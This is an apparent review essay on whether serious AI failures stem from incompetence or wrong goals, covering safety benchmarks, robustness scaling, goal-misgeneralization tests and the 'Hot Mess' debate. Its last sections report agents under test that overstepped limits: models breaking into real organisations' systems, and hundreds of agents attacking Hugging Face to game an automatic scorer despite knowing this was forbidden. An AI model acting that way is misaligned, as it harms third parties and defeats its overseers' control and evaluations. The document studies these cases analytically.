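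Ren and colleagues are also skeptical of the critics' distinction. Their paper has a box headed "Dubious Intuitive Arguments", which includes the argument that alignment should remain the main focus, even if it correlates with capability, because a system's capabilities may generalize when its goal does not. They give two main reasons for distrusting such arguments.

First, verbal arguments predicted the measurements badly. People had argued in similar ways that ImageNet-A and gradient-based attacks test something distinct from capability, yet the correlation with capability was 97.9% for ImageNet-A and −41.8% for gradient-based attacks. For most areas, the paper also gives equally plausible arguments for the opposite side.

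Their other reason is that existing alignment benchmarks mostly track capability. MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had 62.1%. The paper concludes that many distinctions between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference". It adds that if dangerous edge cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them.

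The paper calls an argument "dubious" if it is a poor guide to research priorities unless it is backed by measurement. The argument may still be true. The paper applies the label to arguments on both sides of several research areas, including Hendrycks's own argument that learned proxies must withstand optimization.

On goal misgeneralization, a critic can fairly reply that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena score answers in ordinary conversation, where a system with the intended goal and one with a close proxy will usually behave alike. Their correlation with capability suggests that they don't measure which goal a system has, which is the measurement claim applied to new benchmarks. The correlation can't show that goals always generalize along with skills, because the CoinRun agent's goal did not. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* concedes much of this in a footnote, which says that a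 benchmark with a high correlation might fail to capture a safety property "and how it might diverge from capabilities".

The paper's results also show a pattern like the critics' distinction. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating whatever answer the user prefers, the correlation was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie between what a model knows and how it tends to behave, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measurements. In a footnote to their post, they predict that sycophancy may start to improve with scale. Their demand for measurement is reasonable, but it is a reason to build tests that separate goals from competence, not to drop the distinction.

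### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Researchers on robustness knew about the problem from the start. When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, they also proposed a measure called relative corruption error. It subtracts a classifier's error rate on undamaged photographs before comparing it with AlexNet:

relative corruption error = Σ(Eₛ − E₀) / Σ(Aₛ − A₀)

Here Eₛ is the classifier's error rate on photographs with one kind of damage at severity s, and E₀ is its error rate on undamaged photographs. Aₛ and A₀ are the same error rates for AlexNet. Unlike the benchmark's ordinary score, this measure counts only the extra mistakes that the damage causes.

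Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change between AlexNet and the ResNet family on the relative measure. ResNet-50's ordinary score of 76.7 was much better than AlexNet's 100 (lower is better), but mainly because it made fewer mistakes on all photographs, damaged or not. However, a classifier that got everything wrong would get a perfect relative score of zero, because damage could not make it any less accurate, so the two measures are most useful together. *Safetywashing* reports that later researchers gradually moved away from measures that control for capability.

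Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took a similar approach to shifts that occur without artificial damage. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. For each shift, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on familiar data, and defined a classifier's effective robustness as how far its accuracy exceeds that prediction. Most techniques intended to improve robustness gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, and robustness to artificial damage often did not carry over to them. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but still left a substantial gap between accuracy on familiar and new data.

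Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, across many kinds of model, accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data. This pattern is usually called "accuracy on the line", after the title of their paper, *Accuracy on the Line*. It held for variants of ImageNet and for two WILDS datasets, one of satellite images and one of wildlife camera photographs. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, the tumour dataset. The Camelyon17 result agrees with the wide variation between training runs that the WILDS team found on that dataset.

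For ordinary shifts in images, then, the scale claim has real support, with the important exception of a medical case. But shift can still cause errors even when accuracy on shifted data closely tracks accuracy on familiar data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older classifier gets 80% right on familiar data and 50% on shifted data, while a newer one gets 90% and 70%. The newer classifier ranks higher on both, and its error rate on shifted data is 30% rather than 50%. But that is three times its error rate on familiar data, compared with two and a half times for the older classifier. A developer who judged the newer classifier by familiar data alone would therefore underestimate its error rate on shifted data by a larger factor.

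In *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the shift and found that a network's robustness at one size did not reliably predict its robustness at another. They also found that CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, could be sensitive to very small shifts in new tasks, and that pre-training could have little effect or even do harm under some shifts.

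### Larger language models under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the scale claim more directly by comparing models of different sizes within the Pythia family (up to about 12 billion parameters) and within the Qwen2.5 family (up to 14 billion). They trained each model to classify short texts, for instance emails as spam or not spam, and then added ten tokens (words or fragments of words) chosen to make the model misclassify them. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a larger model got no credit for being a better classifier to begin with.

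Larger models were more robust on some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no apparent difference on a simple task about word lengths. Howe and colleagues conclude that without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust.

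Training against attacks changed the result. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but more computing power. They also often resisted unfamiliar kinds of attack better. In a separate test with harmful requests, Qwen2.5 chat models became steadily harder to break as their size increased. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had already received.

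Attackers had the advantage at every model size in the study. When both sides doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. The advantage narrowed as models grew, and if that trend continued, a large enough model with this training might take more computing power to attack than to defend. The models studied are much smaller than current leading systems, so the projection is uncertain. As far as they go, the results contradict the part of the scale claim that matters most to critics of robustness research, because scale made safety work more effective but did not replace it.

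### Agents that fail on the second attempt

Most of these results concern classifiers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead studied agents that browse the web, run code or handle customers' requests. The Princeton group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from GAIA, which covers general research and file handling, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

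The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made tools fail at random. They measured robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones. An agent that succeeds on 60% of the original tasks and 54% of the reworded ones scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 90% to 81%. Like relative corruption error, this ratio is meant to keep general capability from inflating the score.

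Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the period. Reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but scores were close to the maximum, so these tests may have been too easy. Many models still had trouble with reworded instructions, though the latest ones did modestly better. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service test less often, and the most common remaining violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

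Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

The consistency measure averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04 on that task. One that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, which may partly explain why weak models can look consistent. The formula also limits how inconsistent a highly capable agent can be. An agent that succeeds in 99% of all runs must score at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or about 0.96. Greater capability will therefore remove inconsistency from any fixed set of tasks that agents eventually master. Agents may still be inconsistent in use, though,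 if people keep giving better agents harder work.

The study provides limited evidence about distribution shift. Rewording an instruction is a small shift, and repeating a task under the same conditions involves none. The study used only two sets of tasks, and it excluded deliberate attacks and the question of whether an agent has the right values. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a related study by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), also treats reliability and generalization to unfamiliar data as still worth measuring after benchmark accuracy has reached its ceiling.

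METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, offers another view of reliability by measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours at 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true gap could be wider.

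The gap grows quickly as the required success rate rises. METR assumes that the success rate falls along a logistic curve with the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve through those two points gives a horizon of roughly four minutes at a 99% success rate. This rough extrapolation goes well beyond what the tasks can measure, and errors in the tasks could distort it. Longer horizons at every success rate would still be compatible with the scale claim. The comparison also covers reliability on one collection of tasks, not distribution shift, so it cannot show how much worse the model would do on work unlike anything in its training.

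## Will serious failures come from incompetence or from wrong goals?

Some failures may remain as AI systems become more capable. If those failures come mostly from incompetence, the severity claim, that wrong goals have the worst possible results, could still be true but would matter less in practice. To find out whether they do, researchers first need a way to tell failures of competence from failures caused by wrong goals.

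### The objection that every behaviour fits some goal

In 2021, Koch and Langosco, who both worked on the CoinRun experiment, raised a problem with their own distinction between capability failures and wrong goals. If an observer infers a system's goal by asking which reward its actions would maximise, capability failures don't exist, because any behaviour maximises some reward, even if only a reward for behaving exactly that way. In an example they quote, a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap.

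Judging competence by the intended goal doesn't separate incompetence from wrong goals. An agent too clumsy to reach the coin also behaves as if it wanted something else, so every capability failure still counts as a goal failure. Allowing for mistakes would help only if observers could tell a mistake from an unusual preference. One can also describe a goal failure as a capability failure, by saying that the CoinRun agent never learned the skill of pursuing coins.

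Koch and Langosco concluded that failures lie on a spectrum, from a system losing its skills to a system skilfully doing the wrong thing. They thought the two ends were different enough to make the spectrum useful, even without a sharp boundary. They also warned that a powerful AI might act on a mixture of rules of thumb that happened to work in training, in which case ascribing a goal to it would be little help in predicting its behaviour.

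The objection is correct if "goal" can mean anything that fits a system's behaviour, but both later formal tests exclude goals that only restate what the system did.

### Two tests applied to one maze

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. The "agent" model assumes that the system is pursuing one of a list of possible rewards R. The "device" model assumes that it follows some fixed rule d for what to do in each situation, with no goal. Each model averages over its possibilities, using weights η that express how plausible each one was beforehand:

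- p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)
- p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the system earns little reward in the new setting and the agent model assigns the system's paths the higher probability on average.

The device model can describe any behaviour, but it has to spread its probability over a huge number of rules. In an example made up for this report, a system walks ten steps through a maze with 50 squares and four possible moves, without revisiting a square. If all rules are equally plausible, the device model gives that path a probability of (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. If the path is the only shortest route to its last square, an agent model that assigns equal probability to each square as the goal, and assumes the system takes the shortest route, gives it 1 in 50, which is about 21,000 times higher. If the path wandered instead, its probability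 would be the same under the device model but almost zero under the agent model.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test in a small maze, on a policy (a rule for choosing moves) that had learned to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The table gives negative logarithms of the probabilities, so the model with the lower number explains the behaviour better.

| Situation | Agent model | Device model | Probability of being an agent |
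|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, and the policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, and the policy gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| A robust policy that finds the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test sorts all four cases as intended, though the stuck policy is a fairly close call. The result also depends on the list of goals. Because every square in this maze is a possible goal, the test would probably classify a policy that walked straight to a corner and stayed there as having the corner as its goal.

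Shah and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts the policy that goes to the goal's old location as goal misgeneralization only if a little extra training would have let it reach the moved goal. The maze experiment did not include that training, so we don't know whether the policy meets their definition. The stuck policy does not count as goal misgeneralization under either definition.

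The stricter test is closer to what critics fear, which is a system that could do the right thing but does something else. Langosco and colleagues admit that their test soon becomes impossible to compute in large environments, that a useful list of goals is hard to write, and that the test doesn't naturally fit groups of interacting agents.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked something easier to measure: when a model gets a question wrong, does it make the same mistake every time? Four of the five worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

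error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where all of its error comes from scatter.

A short derivation, which is not in the paper, helps in reading the results. For software tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic checks a model's code passed. If the code passes a particular check with probability p, then

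- the average squared error is 1 − p,
- the squared bias is (1 − p)², and
- the variance is p(1 − p).

On a single check, dividing variance by error leaves p, so error-incoherence is the pass rate. A model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9, and one that always fails scores 0, whether it is persistently pursuing the wrong goal or can't do the task.

The tests covered hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025.

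Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the runs on each question with the shorter half. The longer runs were markedly more incoherent but about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced it, but an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo.

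The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. In a toy task, small networks learned to copy a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their consistent errors shrank faster than their inconsistent ones. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

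Hägele and colleagues infer that future AIs will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a revised blog post, they call their results "a piece of evidence" for this and give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. If accidents can be that large, the forecast counts against the severity claim in two ways, because it implies that blunders are more likely and that they could be disastrous.

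### Objections to the forecast

The forum writer RobertM set out the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the paper's summary emphasises the exceptions. He also objects to measuring incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while hardly ever making a mistake, and its incoherence score is no reason to expect it to be harmless.

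RobertM's other main point is that bias caused by inability differs from bias caused by what a system is inclined to do. The small networks in the toy task missed the lowest point because they were weak, and nobody would call them misaligned. The formula for a single check supports this point, because it gives a score of 0 both to a model that can't do the task and to one that is determined to sabotage it. This is a serious problem for the forecast, which treats bias as a stand-in for a wrong goal.

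In the discussion that followed, the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems. One of the researchers still defended the paper, saying that two of its three comparisons by size or intelligence clearly showed more incoherence in the more capable systems. He also said that a system secretly pursuing its own goals would show up as bias, since it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the tests include situations in which the system would act on those goals.

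*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes another explanation for the result on reasoning length. Perhaps a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can support nearly any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, whatever the model. Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

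The study was also unlikely to find goal misgeneralization, because it was not designed to separate the intended goal from a close proxy. Its main tests had clear right answers, and the researchers believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification. They acknowledge that bias might come to dominate where developers train for a badly chosen objective, and they conclude that such objectives deserve relatively more research.

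We could forecast errors correctly and still not know where most of the harm will come from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of every 100 failures are random blunders that each do one unit of harm, and the other five are competent pursuits of a wrong goal that each do 100 units. Those five would cause 84% of the harm. A system can also become less coherent without becoming weaker. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier suggested that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction that a system applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, effective capability still grows fivefold.

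### Agents under test that reached real systems

Several incidents in 2026 tested this distinction in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006. The instructions said that the setting was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. When there were signs that the targets were real, the newest model eventually stopped, while another still concluded that it was in a simulation. The oldest model recognised in all four of its runs that the system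 was real, but carried on. Anthropic says the model took the real system to be part of the exercise, but the detailed account mentions such reasoning in only two of those runs.

In the other, much larger incident, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside account the same day (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although they recognised that this was out of bounds and unethical. Wijk and colleagues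 spent six days in total at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

Incompetence is a poor explanation of the Hugging Face attack. Over several days, hundreds of agents behaved as we would predict if their aim was to get a passing score, so an agent model should fit their behaviour far better than a device model. The agents also knew where the limits were, which suggests that they could have done what OpenAI intended, though recognising a limit doesn't prove that they could keep to it. Doing the work and getting a passing score usually require the same behaviour when a task is solvable, but different behaviour when it is impossible, much as "get the coin" and "go right" required different behaviour once researchers moved the coin.

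Whether this was goal misgeneralization depends on the agents' training. If training rewarded passing scores however the agents obtained them, the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had in effect given them, which is goal misspecification. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine this question, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Hägele and colleagues expect coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals to remain a problem, so the attack would clearly count against their forecast only if the agents were pursuing a goal nobody had trained for.

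Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. For most of each run, the models misjudged their situation and acted skilfully on that mistake, much as Cruise's taxi kept driving with a woman underneath it. This explanation fits less well for the runs in which a model recognised that its target was real and continued. Anthropic also has an interest in attributing the incidents to mistakes rather than wrong goals, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

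These incidents are a biased sample, because an agent that blunders in a security exercise usually fails it, and nobody writes a report about that. They show that competent misbehaviour on real systems already happens, but not what share of all failures it accounts for. Neither account describes physical injuries, whereas incompetent driving systems have killed people.

### What each side would expect next

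According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein expects harms like industrial accidents or misinformation to be more likely than a single misaligned system that nobody can oppose. One of the Hugging Face investigators is more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the investigator calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

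| Circumstance | If incompetence is the main cause | If wrong goals are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of a model meet the same situation | They fail in different ways, and many don't fail at all | They converge on the same unintended result |
| The system learns the facts it had wrong | It usually stops | It often continues, or finds a reason to |
| Tasks become longer | Errors scatter more | The system has more time to reach the unintended result |
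| Models become more capable | Blunders move to harder work | The system gets further before anyone stops it |

Investigators could check the first two rows by recreating an incident in a properly sealed environment and running it many times. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes repeating the safety-relevant information just before the harmful decision, to see whether the model had lost track of it, and then giving the model an explicit way to ask for more information. Only failures that still occur after both changes would count as evidence of wrong values. The author predicts that few will, and that most of the scatter in long runs comes from models losing track of what they read earlier.

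Such a rerun could test Anthropic's prediction that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. If copies of the oldest model still attacked real-looking targets under those instructions, misunderstanding would be a much weaker explanation of what that model did.
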